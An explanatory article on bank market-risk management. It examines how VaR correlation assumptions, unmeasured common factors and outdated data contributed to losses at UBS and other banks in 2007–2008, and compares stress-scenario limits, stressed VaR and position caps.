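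Suppose a tranche has a 5% chance of a large loss and its insurer has a 2% chance of failing. If the two events are independent, the chance that the bank suffers the loss and has no working insurance is 0.1%. If the insurer fails only when mortgage losses are severe enough to cause the large tranche loss too, that chance is 2%, or 20 times as high. After a large loss on the tranche, the chance that the insurer had failed would be 40%. The insurer's credit rating would not reflect this, because its overall chance of failing is still 2%.

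UBS relied mainly on its own ratings of the monoline insurers. It did not account for wrong-way risk or for how much of its protection came from the same few companies. Other banks were also slow to notice the problem. When the Senior Supervisors Group interviewed firms in November 2007, most managers worried less about counterparties failing than about their market losses. Concern about the monolines then spread across the industry, and some firms wrote down the value of the insurance they had bought.

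The liquidity portfolio had a similar flaw. UBS held it for use in a crisis, but a crisis in US credit made the assets hard to sell. Other firms in the survey also could not easily turn their reserves of mortgage-backed securities into cash.

### A changed correlation or an unmeasured factor

Three of UBS's businesses lost large sums at once, as could happen if correlations between them rose. But two different errors can produce simultaneous losses, and they need different remedies.

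In the ten-desk bank, each desk's VaR is correct, and the bank is wrong only about the correlation between the desks. A cautious risk manager can allow for this by assuming a correlation of 1, which raises the firm's VaR from 100 to 189.

The problem of an unmeasured common factor arises when a desk has a dangerous position with a measured VaR of zero. Every term for that position in the square-root formula is then zero, so the position adds nothing to the firm's VaR, even under the most pessimistic assumption about correlation.

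The table applies several corrections to the $1 billion tranche with $40 million of protection, treating its measured VaR as exactly zero.

| Correction | What the risk report would show |
|---|---|
| Set every correlation to 1 | VaR of zero |
| Triple every VaR | VaR of zero |
| Report positions before subtracting hedges | Position of $1 billion |
| Test a 40% fall in the tranche's value | Loss of $360 million |

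The super-senior tranches account for about half of UBS's write-downs. If they were as close to VaR neutral as the bank believed, adjusting the correlations between desks could not have revealed that half of the loss. This is a rough estimate because the Swiss Federal Banking Commission does not publish VaR figures for each desk. The Commission says that no single cause explains the losses and that UBS had not weighed the causes against one another.

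Correlation would still have mattered once the bank had measured the risk. Suppose three desks each report a VaR of zero on their mortgage positions when the true figure is 50. Their combined VaR is zero whatever the correlation, so the bank has to correct the desks' figures first. If it then assumes a correlation of 0.2 when the true correlation is 1, it calculates a combined VaR of about 102 instead of 150. In this example, the missing measurements account for about two-thirds of the error and the wrong correlation for the rest.

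Historical data would have done little to reveal either error. When house prices are rising, the prices of AAA mortgage securities hardly move, so their measured volatility is low and their measured correlation reflects only small daily changes. This fits the earlier model of a common factor that is usually small and occasionally enormous. To find such a factor, a bank has to ask what each position depends on, and it can do this before the factor has caused any losses.

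UBS had some warnings about its subprime exposure. After Dillon Read's losses, its internal auditors pointed out that the lower tranches of a CDO can erode suddenly. A risk committee asked whether the investment bank had similar exposures, but got an answer only after the crisis had begun. The bank's own analysts were publishing pessimistic research on subprime mortgages, though they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. These warnings could probably have led UBS to discover how much it held, but not necessarily how far prices could fall.

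The simplest improvement would have been to report the full positions. Executives would then have seen $50 billion of super-senior tranches, though those who trusted the AAA rating might have accepted them anyway. Several firms in the supervisors' survey recommended returning to simple limits on nominal size, which do not depend on any estimate of correlation. These limits are crude, because they treat $1 billion of Treasury bills the same as $1 billion of CDOs, but they would have applied to a position that counted as zero in VaR.

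### The survey of eleven firms

The Senior Supervisors Group consisted of seven agencies from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. They sent a long questionnaire to eleven of the largest banks and securities firms, which had fared very differently in the early months of the crisis, and met their senior managers in November 2007. In February 2008 they discussed their observations with the industry, including representatives of five more firms.

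This design can show which practices went with smaller losses, but not whether those practices reduced the losses. The supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they judged how well each one managed risk. They rarely say how many firms a finding applies to. They finished the report before the worst of the crisis and called it an interim assessment.

Firms with larger problems often kept using correlation estimates from better times, while firms that avoided large losses could change these assumptions quickly, and some of them had separate risk measures for calm and stressed markets. This contrast is the survey's most direct support for the idea that outdated correlations did damage. But the firms that avoided large losses also tended to check credit ratings for themselves and share information between businesses, and some had spotted the danger as early as mid-2006, so their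 treatment of correlation may not explain why they did better.

Most firms nevertheless told the Senior Supervisors Group that their VaR measures had performed as expected. That is hard to reconcile with the third quarter of 2007, when trading losses exceeded VaR on two to sixteen days per firm. Losses should exceed a 99% VaR less than once a quarter on average. UBS had sixteen such days at the 99% level, its first since 1998, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*.

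The managers perhaps meant that VaR had done what a measure based on past data can do. Some stressed that it could never capture a shock worse than any in that data. This is a reasonable defence of VaR as a statistic, but it does little to justify a system of limits that depends on it. If nobody expected VaR to work in a crisis, the firms needed another limit on crisis losses. Those with the worst results tended to rely on only one or a few measures.

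The firms also reported that using newer market data raised their VaR by between about 10% and at least 200%, with most increases between 30% and 80%. An increase in that typical range would raise the ten-desk bank's VaR from 100 to between 130 and 180 without any new trades. The supervisors attribute most of the days on which losses exceeded VaR to higher volatility and higher correlation, but they do not separate their effects. Elsewhere in the report, most firms mention only volatility.

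Stress tests had a mixed record. Some firms' scenarios roughly matched the market moves that followed. Other firms underestimated how far the extra yield that investors demanded on riskier debt would rise and how long it would stay high. Many firms planned to change how much diversification their stress tests assumed, and some were already reducing it. Several firms that lost money had used the same historical data for their stress tests as for their VaR, so the tests added no new information.

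The survey also describes a hedging problem much like the crowding among quantitative funds. There were few ways to bet against subprime mortgages, so many firms used the same credit indices. Heavy demand for these hedges drove their prices away from the prices of the securities being hedged. At some firms, separate desks relied on the same hedge without coordinating, so each desk's protection was less reliable than it appeared.

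Some firms with smaller losses instead added up their positions across all businesses and hedged the total centrally. The treasurer in the simulation by Dresel and colleagues does something similar, trading last to bring the whole bank to its limit. Managers warned against concluding too much from one success. A central hedge can also make desks less careful, because someone else will deal with the risks they create.

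### Twenty self-assessments

After Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Senior Supervisors Group, which now included Canada and Japan, published a second review, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009). Twenty large firms completed self-assessments for it in the first quarter of 2009, comparing their practices with 188 recommendations and observations from earlier studies. The supervisors then interviewed fifteen of these firms. Separate interviews with thirteen firms covered funding, because many firms had financed hard-to-sell assets with loans they had to renew every few days or even every night, a problem that better correlation estimates would not have solved.

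The supervisors thought the firms had rated themselves too highly, partly because some took full credit for improvements they had only planned. All twenty firms said they fully followed the recommendations on internal communication, but only seven said so for the recommendations on identifying concentrations of risk. The other thirteen claimed partial success. Because firms had an incentive to rate themselves favorably, the weaknesses they admitted are probably more reliable than their claims of success.

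Two-thirds of the firms said they only partly followed a set of recommendations that included considering correlations between exposures, adding up credit risks across the firm, and checking what positions a counterparty had with others. Each firm gave one answer for the whole set, so the figure does not show how many fell short on correlation. Some lacked the computer systems to do any of this quickly. One firm could add up its exposure to a single large counterparty within a day, but at times in the autumn of 2008 it needed the figures for a dozen or more.

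Many firms also acknowledged that VaR based on volatilities and correlations from a short period gives loss estimates too small to use in deciding how much capital to hold. Several admitted that they had taken different risks from those their boards thought they were taking.

The Senior Supervisors Group also found that few boards were willing to express the sum of their individual limits as an overall risk appetite. It did not say whether that sum should be a simple total or allow for diversification. With a simple total, the board of the ten-desk bank would see that it had approved desk limits adding up to 189 as well as a firm-wide limit of 100, and could then decide whether the bank could survive a loss of 189. At UBS, a total of VaR limits would still have missed most of the risk, because $50 billion of super-senior tranches used so little of those limits.

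## What banks' own VaR and trading results show

Banks backtest their VaR figures by comparing each day's trading result with the VaR they calculated the evening before, and counting the days when the loss was larger, called exceedances. A correct 99% VaR should produce exceedances on 1% of days, or two or three in a year of 250 trading days.

Even with a correct VaR, a bank has about an 11% chance of having five or more exceedances in a year by chance, but only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of ten or more. The pre-crisis capital rules, which Jorion describes, therefore allowed four exceedances a year without penalty. Up to that point, a bank's capital for general market risk was normally at least three times its average VaR over the past 60 days. With more exceedances, the multiplier rose in steps to a maximum of four at ten exceedances. A bank with 25 exceedances therefore faced the same penalty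 as a bank with ten, about a third more capital.

### Five US banks before and during the crisis

The clearest record comes from daily figures that banks gave the Federal Reserve in confidence. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) uses them to compare 99% VaR with trading results at five large US banks. The data begin in the early 2000s for most of the banks, and the study's crisis period starts in June 2007.

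The last two columns of the table show the growth, from the earlier years to the crisis, in each bank's average VaR and in the loss the bank actually exceeded on 1% of days.

| Bank | Exceedances before the crisis | Exceedances in the crisis | Growth in average VaR | Growth in actual 1-in-100 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% of days | 4.0% of days | 2.3 times | 6.7 times |
| 2 | none | 10.0% | 2.2 times | 59 times |
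| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 2.3 times | 5.4 times |
| 4 | none | 5.1% | 1.9 times | 22 times |
| 5 | too little data | 2.7% | – | – |

VaR roughly doubled at all four banks with enough data, while their actual losses grew at least fivefold. The exact loss multiples for banks 2 and 4 deserve little weight because a few enormous losses determine them. Bank 2's worst loss exceeded that day's VaR by about 38 times the bank's average VaR.

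Before the crisis these banks' VaRs looked too cautious, at 1.8 to 3.5 times the loss that the bank actually exceeded on 1% of days. Part of the reason is that the trading results included fees, commissions and interest, while VaR covered only changes in the value of positions. If a bank has a VaR of 100 and earns a steady 40 a day in fees, its positions must lose more than 140 before its overall loss exceeds VaR. If gains and losses on the positions are normally distributed, that happens on about one day in 1,800 instead of one in 100. Fee income of 40 is plausible because average daily trading results before the crisis were 37% to 50% of VaR, though not all of that was fee income.

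German data support this explanation. Jaschke, Stahl and Stehle, whose work Jorion cites, compared the VaRs of thirteen German banks with results that excluded such income. They found these VaRs much less conservative than those of American banks.

The same pattern of cautious VaRs that then fail in a crisis has appeared in other periods. Berkowitz and O'Brien studied six US banks from January 1998 to March 2000. A correct VaR would have given each bank about five exceedances, but only one bank had more than three. Most of the exceedances came between August and October 1998, around Russia's default. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, extended the later study and found that VaRs were too high again after the crisis. Not every bank's VaR was too low during the crisis. Tran (2017), in *Value-at-Risk estimates*, examined seven international banks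 from 2001 to 2012 and found that some continued to overstate their risk even then.

### Why clustering matters more than the count

Over the whole period, the exceedance rates of four of the five US banks did not differ significantly from 1%, so those banks would have passed a check of the total alone. But almost all the exceedances came after June 2007.

Suppose the ten-desk bank, with its firm-wide VaR limit of 100, has ten exceedances in 1,000 trading days, exactly the expected number, and loses 120 on each. If the days are scattered over the four years, the bank loses 120 about every five months and has time to earn the money back. If all ten fall within one quarter, it loses 1,200, or twelve times its limit, before a yearly review takes place.

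Clustering also means that the limits were too loose on those days. In the crisis, bank 1's average VaR was 62% of the loss it exceeded on 1% of days. If every desk in the ten-desk bank made the same error, a desk at its limit of 18.9 would have a true VaR of about 31. The firm's true VaR would be about 160 even if the correlation stayed at 0.2, and no desk would have breached a limit.

O'Brien and Szerszen used two tests for clustering. One checks whether an exceedance is more likely on the day after another exceedance. The other checks whether the gaps between exceedances have the lengths expected if exceedances were independent. Within the crisis period, banks 1, 4 and 5 failed both tests, and bank 3 was borderline. Bank 2, which had the worst record, passed both because it had exceedances at a similar rate throughout the crisis. A clustering test therefore cannot replace a count of exceedances,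 and its result depends on the period tested.

The exceedances clustered because VaR moved slowly. The banks estimated it from one to five years of market history, and on average they took about a month to add new data. O'Brien and Szerszen found that swings lasting a quarter or less accounted for 80% to 98% of the variation in the size of daily gains and losses in the crisis, but only 10% to 22% of the variation in VaR.

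### Models that react faster

O'Brien and Szerszen also calculated VaR with simpler models, which used only each bank's trading results from the past two years, not its positions. One model set VaR at the loss the bank had exceeded on 1% of those days. It was reasonably accurate before the crisis but then failed much as the banks' own VaRs did, with losses exceeding its VaR on 2.7% to 6.8% of days.

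A second type of model, known as GARCH, updates its estimate of volatility every day:

σ²ₜ = b₀ + b₁σ²ₜ₋₁ + b₂ε²ₜ₋₁

Here σ²ₜ is the variance expected for today, σ²ₜ₋₁ is the variance expected for yesterday, and εₜ₋₁ is the difference between yesterday's trading result and its forecast. A large difference raises the next morning's estimate, and the effect then fades. This model still had too many exceedances in the crisis, but they showed little clustering. It improved greatly on the VaRs of banks 2 and 4, but only slightly on those of banks 1, 3 and 5.

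For banks 2 and 4, a GARCH model with a fat-tailed Student t distribution did worse than one with a normal distribution. It treated extreme losses as occasional outliers to be expected, so it raised its estimate of volatility too little. The normal model overreacted to single large losses. During the crisis, its VaRs mostly predicted the size of the next day's gain or loss slightly less well than the banks' own VaRs did.

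GARCH would be hard to use for desk limits. A bank cannot tell from a model of the whole firm's results which desk is taking the risk. It could fit a model to each desk, but desks at their limits would then have to sell after every large loss, as the quantitative funds did in August 2007. O'Brien and Szerszen suggest using such a model alongside the bank's existing VaR, which seems the better use.

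### Did banks misjudge diversification?

A bank's total VaR can be too high because the bank overstates its individual risks or understates how much they offset one another. The second possibility attracted attention after Pérignon, Deng and Wang examined 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks and found two exceedances, when a correct VaR would have produced about 74.

In their master's project, *Do Banks Underestimate VaR Diversification?* (2007), Lin and Qin tested this on the same six banks and five large US ones. They used the square-root formula and correlations between market indices to combine each bank's published VaRs for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads. If the bank's published total was higher than the result, the bank had allowed for less diversification than the indices implied.

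Canadian banks tended to understate diversification between 1999 and 2006. The Bank of Montreal was the most extreme case, with a calculated total VaR on average 30% below the published one. US banks did not show this tendency, and Bank of America's published VaR was consistently lower than the calculated one from 2000 to 2004. Pérignon and Smith (2010), in *Diversification and Value-at-Risk*, also found that US banks did not systematically understate diversification. The banks' figures were close to Pérignon and Smith's own estimates and quite often larger. Pérignon and Smith concluded that the VaRs for the separate types of risk must have been biased too.

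Lin and Qin's benchmark assumes a large benefit from diversification. The Canadian indices had an average correlation of only 0.037, so the formula treats the five risks as almost unrelated. It also ignores whether the bank's positions are long or short. The Bank of Montreal may have been less mistaken than the comparison suggests, since an allowance for higher correlation in a crisis would look the same as a mistake in these data.

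Neither study contradicts the crisis record. Lin and Qin's data and Pérignon and Smith's data both end in early 2007, so they cover years when the Federal Reserve's figures also show VaRs that were too high. Both studies also test only the offsetting between broad types of risk. At Goldman Sachs in 2006, losing all of that offsetting would have multiplied total VaR by 1.7. Actual 1-in-100 losses at the four banks in the Federal Reserve study grew at least fivefold, so most of the error probably lay within the VaRs for each type of risk, in their estimates of volatility or diversification.

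### Correlation between banks

Crowding would be a danger if banks' trading results moved together. Jorion looked for this in the capital charges that eleven US banks calculated from VaR between 1998 and 2003. Quarterly changes in these charges had an average correlation of −0.033, and the correlation was significantly different from zero for only one of the 55 pairs of banks. In the third quarter of 1998, when critics say VaR limits forced banks to sell, the total charge rose by just 4.5%. Jorion points out that volatility may have risen while banks cut their positions, which would leave VaR about the same. The small rise is therefore weak evidence against forced selling.

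Banks' VaRs rose together in the 2007–2008 crisis. Among the four banks that O'Brien and Szerszen could follow throughout, the average correlation between VaRs increased from 0.19 to 0.71. They attribute this increase to a slow rise in every bank's VaR over many months, and doubt that such a slow rise could have caused the rapid feedback that critics describe.

The average correlation between the same banks' daily trading results fell from 0.25 before the crisis to 0.12 during it. A few huge losses at banks 2 and 4 explain some of the decline, because they dominate the calculation and did not coincide with comparable losses elsewhere. But the correlation between banks 1 and 3, which had no such losses, also fell, from 0.27 to 0.19. Daily figures may understate the connection, because banks can lose heavily in the same months without doing so on the same days. In Berkowitz and O'Brien's earlier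 data, the average correlation between banks was 0.17 for daily results and about twice that for five-day results.

### Goldman Sachs' published figures

Goldman Sachs' *2008 Annual Report* breaks VaR down by type of market, much as JPMorgan Chase does. In 2006, a calm year, the average one-day VaRs were $49 million for interest rates, $72 million for shares, $21 million for currencies and $30 million for commodities. They add up to $172 million, but the total VaR was $101 million. The diversification benefit was therefore $71 million, or 41% of the sum.

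The next table repeats the calculation for other dates. Its last column gives the single correlation, applied to every pair of the four risks, that would produce the published total under the square-root formula. The 2025 figures come from Stock Analysis' *The Goldman Sachs Group Average Daily Value At Risk by Category*, which appears to add four quarterly averages, so only the ratios are usable.

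| Period | Sum of four VaRs | Total VaR | Diversification benefit | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 2006 | $172m | $101m | 41% | 0.06 |
| Average, 2007 | $234m | $138m | 41% | 0.02 |
| Average, 2008 | $288m | $180m | 38% | 0.08 |
| End of November 2007 | $255m | $134m | 47% | −0.05 |
| End of November 2008 | $335m | $244m | 27% | 0.07 |
| Average, 2025 | – | – | 43% | 0.00 |

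The diversification benefit barely shrank on average in 2008, but it fell by 20 percentage points between the two year-ends. Most of that fall came from a greater concentration in interest-rate risk and had little to do with correlation. Interest-rate VaR more than doubled to $228 million and rose from 41% to 68% of the sum of the four VaRs, leaving the other risks too small to offset much of it. Even if the four risks had been uncorrelated on both dates, the benefit would have fallen from 44% to 29%.

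Goldman estimated the correlations in its model from past data, so they cannot show whether the risks offset one another on the worst days of 2008. Backtesting helps little. Goldman publishes VaR at the 95% level, so its losses should exceed VaR on about 13 days a year. They did so on 13 days in 2008 and 10 in 2007. By that test, its VaR was accurate in the worst year for banks since the Depression, but the report does not show when in 2008 those 13 days fell.

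Goldman also left some positions out of VaR, including private shares, distressed loans and loans backed by commercial property, because they were hard to sell or subject to sale restrictions. In November 2007, a 10% fall in the value of those in its trading businesses would have cost about $2.3 billion, more than 17 times the total VaR of $134 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a 10% fall is much rarer than a loss at the 95% level. But backtesting the VaR figure could not have revealed anything about these positions.

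Recent counts of VaR exceedances look ordinary. *Goldman tripped up by VAR in Q4* reports that Goldman Sachs had two in the second quarter of 2025, the quarter of the tariff turmoil, and one in the fourth.

### The Joint Forum's review

The Joint Forum, a group of banking, securities and insurance supervisors, reported in *Developments in Modelling Risk Aggregation* (2010) that it had found no evidence that risk-aggregation models had contributed to any failures in the crisis. These models combine a firm's separate risks into one figure. The report seems to directly challenge the idea that misjudged diversification did serious damage.

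The Joint Forum's report rests on interviews with firms and supervisors between April and September 2009. The Joint Forum did not report backtests or reconstruct the accounts of firms that had collapsed, and the firms available for interview in 2009 were mostly survivors. The word "failures" also leaves out firms such as UBS, which lost tens of billions of dollars but did not fail. The models often covered credit and operational risk across a whole group, and many firms had built them to divide capital between businesses, so they differed from a system of desk limits.

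Elsewhere in the review, however, the supervisors generally thought that firms' aggregation methods had been inadequate in the crisis. Many firms admitted that their models were less precise than they had believed, and few users thought that an event with a modelled probability of 0.1% was really a 1-in-1,000-year event. Yet most firms planned no major changes. The "no evidence" finding therefore shows little more than that nobody had traced a collapse to one of these models.

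Firms' estimates of how much diversification reduced their measured risk ranged from zero to 60%, and varied widely even among seemingly similar firms. The Joint Forum suspected that differences in method explained much of this variation. A firm that divides its risks into more categories will typically report a larger benefit than another firm with the same positions.

For example, suppose Goldman had split the $228 million interest-rate VaR in its November 2008 table into two equal, uncorrelated categories, such as US and foreign rates. Each would have a VaR of $161 million. The five VaRs would then add up to $429 million, while the bank's total VaR would still be $244 million, so the reported diversification benefit would rise from 27% to 43%. The shares in the previous table are therefore useful for following one bank over time, as long as it keeps the same categories, but they are a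 poor basis for comparing banks.

The interviews also suggest why such errors persist. Business managers complained when a model restricted them too much, but seldom when it restricted them too little. Backtesting did little to correct the errors because firms had too few extreme days to test.

### The missing desk records

A table of VaR by market type cannot show how much diversification a bank assumes between its desks. Ten desks may all contribute to the interest-rate figure, and one desk that trades convertible bonds may contribute to both interest rates and shares. If those ten desks make the same bet, the published diversification benefit does not change, because it measures only offsetting between interest rates and the other three markets. Morgan Stanley's August 2007 loss probably arose inside its equity figure in this way.

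The Federal Reserve study does not fill the gap either, because its confidential data cover each bank as a whole. Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier came closer with daily figures for the business units of a single bank from 2001 to 2004. According to O'Brien and Szerszen, Berkowitz and his coauthors found inaccurate VaRs in some business lines, but those were quiet years.

Arithmetic shows that every desk could be within its limit while the firm lost far more than planned. The histories of UBS and Morgan Stanley are consistent with this, but outsiders cannot check it desk by desk for any bank in the crisis, because no public record gives individual desks' limits in 2007 and 2008, how much of each limit the desk was using, or what it lost each day. Supervisors might be able to check it for March 2020 by comparing desk limits with each desk's daily results in the data that Bräuning and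 colleagues used, which cover that month.

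## Limits based on stress scenarios

Banks' VaR figures were too low in 2007 and 2008 partly because they were calculated from data on quiet years. A bank can avoid that problem by choosing a stress scenario, a set of market moves such as a 30% fall in share prices together with a two-percentage-point rise in the yields of risky bonds. It then works out what each desk would lose if all these moves happened at once. Every desk faces the same moves, so the bank can add up the results without estimating the correlation between desks.

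### One scenario for every desk

Take a bank with four desks that limits its loss in one such scenario to 100.

| Desk | Result in the scenario | Result if the three losing desks cut positions by 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | −60 | −51 |
| Corporate bonds | −50 | −43 |
| Emerging markets | −30 | −26 |
| Government bonds | +20 | +20 |
| Firm | −120 | −100 |

The firm is 20 over its limit. The three losing desks together lose 140, so if each cuts its positions by 20/140, or about 14%, the firm's loss falls to the limit of 100. The bank could also ask the shares desk alone to cut its positions by a third. Either way, the risk managers know in advance how much each cut will reduce the scenario loss. In a VaR system, the effect of cutting one desk's positions depends on its correlations with all the other desks, and the desk head can dispute those correlations.

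The bank may not get the gain of 20 on government bonds. The traders may have sold the bonds before the crisis comes, or government bonds may fall along with shares, as they did on some days in April 2025. If a gain comes from insurance, the insurer may be unable to pay. Counting half the gain puts the bank's loss at 130, and counting none puts it at 140. But if the bank gives no credit for gains, a desk that hedges other desks' risks gives the bank no extra room under its limit. It seems reasonable to give more credit for Treasuries that the bank owns outright than for insurance from a company with many similar customers.

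A scenario limit uses fixed market moves, so it does not loosen after a quiet year. It also does not make desks sell just because volatility has risen, as a VaR limit can.

A limit based on a single stress scenario does not constrain a desk that profits in that scenario. Short sellers profit when shares crash, so under a crash scenario they could double their positions and the firm's calculated loss would shrink. They would then lose heavily in a sharp rally, which can also happen during a crisis. To limit their positions, the bank needs a second scenario in which shares rise.

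### How diversification returns

Suppose desk X loses 60 in scenario A and 10 in scenario B, and desk Y the reverse.

| | Loss in A | Loss in B | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk X | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Desk Y | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 70 | 120 |

The firm loses 70 in either scenario, so the bank could set a firm-wide limit of 70 and still give each desk a limit of 60. The desk limits then add up to 120, which is 50 more than the firm-wide limit. That gap is a diversification benefit that nobody has estimated or approved, and relying on it is safe only if A and B do not happen together. A crisis that combined each desk's worst case would cost the firm 120. If A and B both happened in full, one after the other, the loss would be 140.

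Under the square-root formula, two desks with VaRs of 60 have a combined VaR of 70 only if their correlation is −0.32. A limit system that appears more cautious than VaR can therefore assume more diversification than the ten-desk bank did with its correlation of 0.2.

The gap is real only if A and B can happen together. If A is a rise in interest rates and B is a fall, they cannot happen on the same day, and desks X and Y do offset each other. If A is a collapse in mortgage securities and B is the failure of the companies that insure them, A could easily cause B, and the bank should add a third scenario that combines the two.

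More scenarios can also widen the gap. Imagine ten desks, each with its own worst scenario, in which it loses 60 while the other nine lose 10 each. The firm loses 150 in every scenario, but the desks' worst losses add up to 600. In general,

maxₛ Σᵢ Lᵢ(s) ≤ Σᵢ maxₛ Lᵢ(s)

where Lᵢ(s) is the loss of desk i in scenario s. The left side is the firm's loss in its worst scenario, and the right side is the sum of the desks' worst losses. They are equal only if one scenario is the worst for every desk. A bank should report both figures to its board, for the same reason that the ten-desk bank should report 189 as well as 100.

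Using a single scenario for every limit would close the gap, but it could allow large losses in other scenarios. If the bank tested only scenario A, desk Y could hold six times its present position before its calculated loss reached 60, and that position would lose 360 in scenario B.

### Choosing the moves

The simplest source of scenarios is history. A bank can apply the price moves of autumn 2008 to its present positions, and nobody can dismiss the combination as impossible because it has already happened. But in early 2007, a bank that replayed the crises of 1987 and 1998 would have learned little about super-senior tranches, which neither crisis had tested. A hypothetical scenario can include an unprecedented event, such as a nationwide fall in house prices, but managers may reject the scenario as unrealistic, as UBS did with harsher assumptions.

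The direction of each move matters as much as its size. Every year the US Federal Reserve tests large banks against a hypothetical severe recession. In the 2026 scenario, share prices fall by 58% and the ten-year Treasury yield falls by 1.8 percentage points to 2.3% (Federal Reserve, 2026).

If a bank set its own limits using those two moves, a desk with $100 million of shares would show a loss of $58 million. A desk with $360 million of ten-year Treasuries would show a gain of about $57 million, so the firm would lose only about $1 million. If yields rose by 1.8 points instead, the Treasuries would lose about $48 million and the firm about $106 million. Choosing the direction of yields therefore means making a judgement about correlation, even though no correlation appears in the calculation.

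The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) criticises the Federal Reserve's scenario for assuming that the central bank cuts interest rates as unemployment rises. This leaves out a recession in which rising costs keep inflation high and the central bank refuses to cut. Loan losses would then grow while bonds lost value. The criticism looks sound, since shares and bonds have fallen together in past supply shocks. But a scenario with high rates would miss recessions in which the central bank does cut, so a bank that trades both shares and bonds needs at least two scenarios.

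In a reverse stress test, the bank picks a loss it could not survive, then searches for market moves that would cause it. For desks X and Y, searching for ways the firm could lose 120 would lead directly to the combination of A and B, which the original scenarios treated separately.

Many sets of market moves could produce the same loss, and it is difficult to decide which to take seriously. One method looks for the least extreme set. If the firm's results are normally distributed with a mean of zero and change in proportion to market moves, that set lies L/σ standard deviations from an ordinary day, where L is the loss and σ is the standard deviation of the firm's results.

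Suppose two desks each have a standard deviation of 20, and a combined loss of 200 would be fatal to the bank. The least extreme fatal scenario is 8.5 standard deviations away if the correlation between the desks is −0.3, but only 5.1 if it is 0.9. A bank that ranks scenarios by this distance could dismiss the most dangerous one because of a correlation it estimated in good years. It would do better to list the fatal combinations of losses first and then ask what event could cause each one.

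### Stressed VaR and caps on size

The Basel reforms of 2009 introduced stressed VaR, which applies the price moves from a twelve-month period of severe stress to a bank's current positions. Banks had to hold capital against both ordinary and stressed VaR, so a run of quiet years could no longer reduce the whole requirement.

Suppose that, for the ten-desk bank, volatility in the stress year was twice its present level and the average correlation between desks was 0.46, the figure for national stock indices in 2008. With every desk at its limit of 18.9, each desk's stressed VaR would be 37.8 and the firm's would be about 271. If the board limited the firm's stressed VaR to 100, the desks would have to cut their positions to 37% of their current size. A limit of 200 would let them keep 74%.

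Stressed VaR still lets one desk's gains offset another's losses to the extent they would have in the stress year. The ten desks' stressed VaRs sum to 378, so the firm's figure of 271 includes a diversification benefit of 107. Like any VaR, stressed VaR also does not measure how large losses beyond its confidence level could be. The expected shortfall rules in the next section also use a stress period.

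Caps on gross size or concentration don't require estimates of correlation or volatility. A bank might cap its super-senior tranches at $5 billion before subtracting hedges, or cap the total of all positions that depend on US mortgages at $10 billion. The second cap would have been more useful at UBS, where three businesses held different products with the same underlying risk.

A related measure, called "jump-to-zero", assumes that a bond's issuer defaults and pays nothing back. For the desk with 61 bonds and a one-day VaR of zero, it would give a loss of 100 for every issuer, or 6,100 in total. A limit on each issuer would still let the desk keep adding bonds from new issuers, so the bank would also need to cap the total.

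The table compares the five methods, treating unused capacity as room for risk that a bank could have taken safely.

| Method | Failure it catches | Failure it misses | Cost in unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical scenario | Hedges that failed in an earlier crisis | New products and crises with a new cause | Highest for desks that an old crisis hit but a new one would not |
| Hypothetical scenario | A common factor that has not yet caused losses | Events the designers ruled out | Grows with the severity of the scenario |
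| Reverse stress test | Combinations that other scenarios keep apart | Positions that the bank's models price wrongly | None until the bank adds the result to its limits |
| Stressed VaR | Limits that loosen in quiet years | Rare defaults and crowding absent from the stress year | 26% to 63% of the VaR limit in the example |
| Gross or concentration cap | Large positions with little measured risk | Differences in risk between positions of equal size | Highest for well-hedged desks |

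Caps on gross positions can restrict low-risk trading. If a market maker owns $1 billion of one Treasury bond and has sold short $1 billion of a very similar one, its gross position is $2 billion but its risk is small. A cap tight enough to prevent a dangerous position in mortgage securities could shut this business down, so banks need different caps for different assets. Banks also have good reason to use several methods of limiting risk, because each misses something that another can detect.

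### Stress limits at UBS today

UBS now combines most of these methods. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the bank's main portfolio-wide measures of market risk are stress loss and VaR, and its board approves limits on both. The bank sets stress limits at several levels of its hierarchy, using scenarios based on past crises and on events that have never happened. It also has separate limits on concentrations and on losses if an issuer's debt becomes worthless.

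The stress loss also depends on how long the bank would need to sell or hedge a position in a crisis. If a price falls by 3 points a day for ten days, a desk that sells everything at the end of the first day loses 3 points, while one that sells a tenth of its position at the end of each day loses an average of 16.5 points. UBS sets a minimum period for every position, however easy it is to sell, because a bank may not recognise a crisis at once. With a five-day minimum, the first desk's loss would count as 15 points.

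That rule addresses a mistake that both the quantitative funds and UBS's liquidity managers made in 2007, but setting a minimum holding period still requires guessing how crowded a market will be.

UBS runs a combined stress test that covers loans and future income as well as trading. It chooses one "binding" scenario for this test and uses it to monitor the whole group against its targets for capital, earnings and leverage. The 2025 scenario was a global crisis that starts with a fall in world trade and leads several governments to default. In 2026 UBS replaced it with a trade war in which inflation rises, the economy shrinks and the dollar falls against the Swiss franc.

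The change illustrates the problem with desks X and Y. A position that lost little in the 2025 scenario may lose a lot in the 2026 one, even without any new trades. UBS has other limits that could catch such a position in the meantime. It also warns that it could suffer material losses if correlations in a crisis differ markedly from those it models, so it does not regard stress testing as a complete answer.

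UBS's average one-day VaR in 2025 was $10 million at the 95% level, excluding some positions inherited from Credit Suisse. UBS publishes no comparable figure for its stress losses or its desks' limits. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much diversification it assumes, because they cannot see how far the sum of the desks' worst losses exceeds the worst loss for the whole bank.

### Losses at banks that had stress limits

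JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives held by its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. The office had limits on both VaR and stress losses, but a US Senate inquiry found that it exceeded its various limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of that year. In 2021 Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, an investment firm that had borrowed heavily to bet on a few shares, defaulted. The bank had set limits on its potential losses to Archegos in a stress scenario but let the firm exceed them for months.

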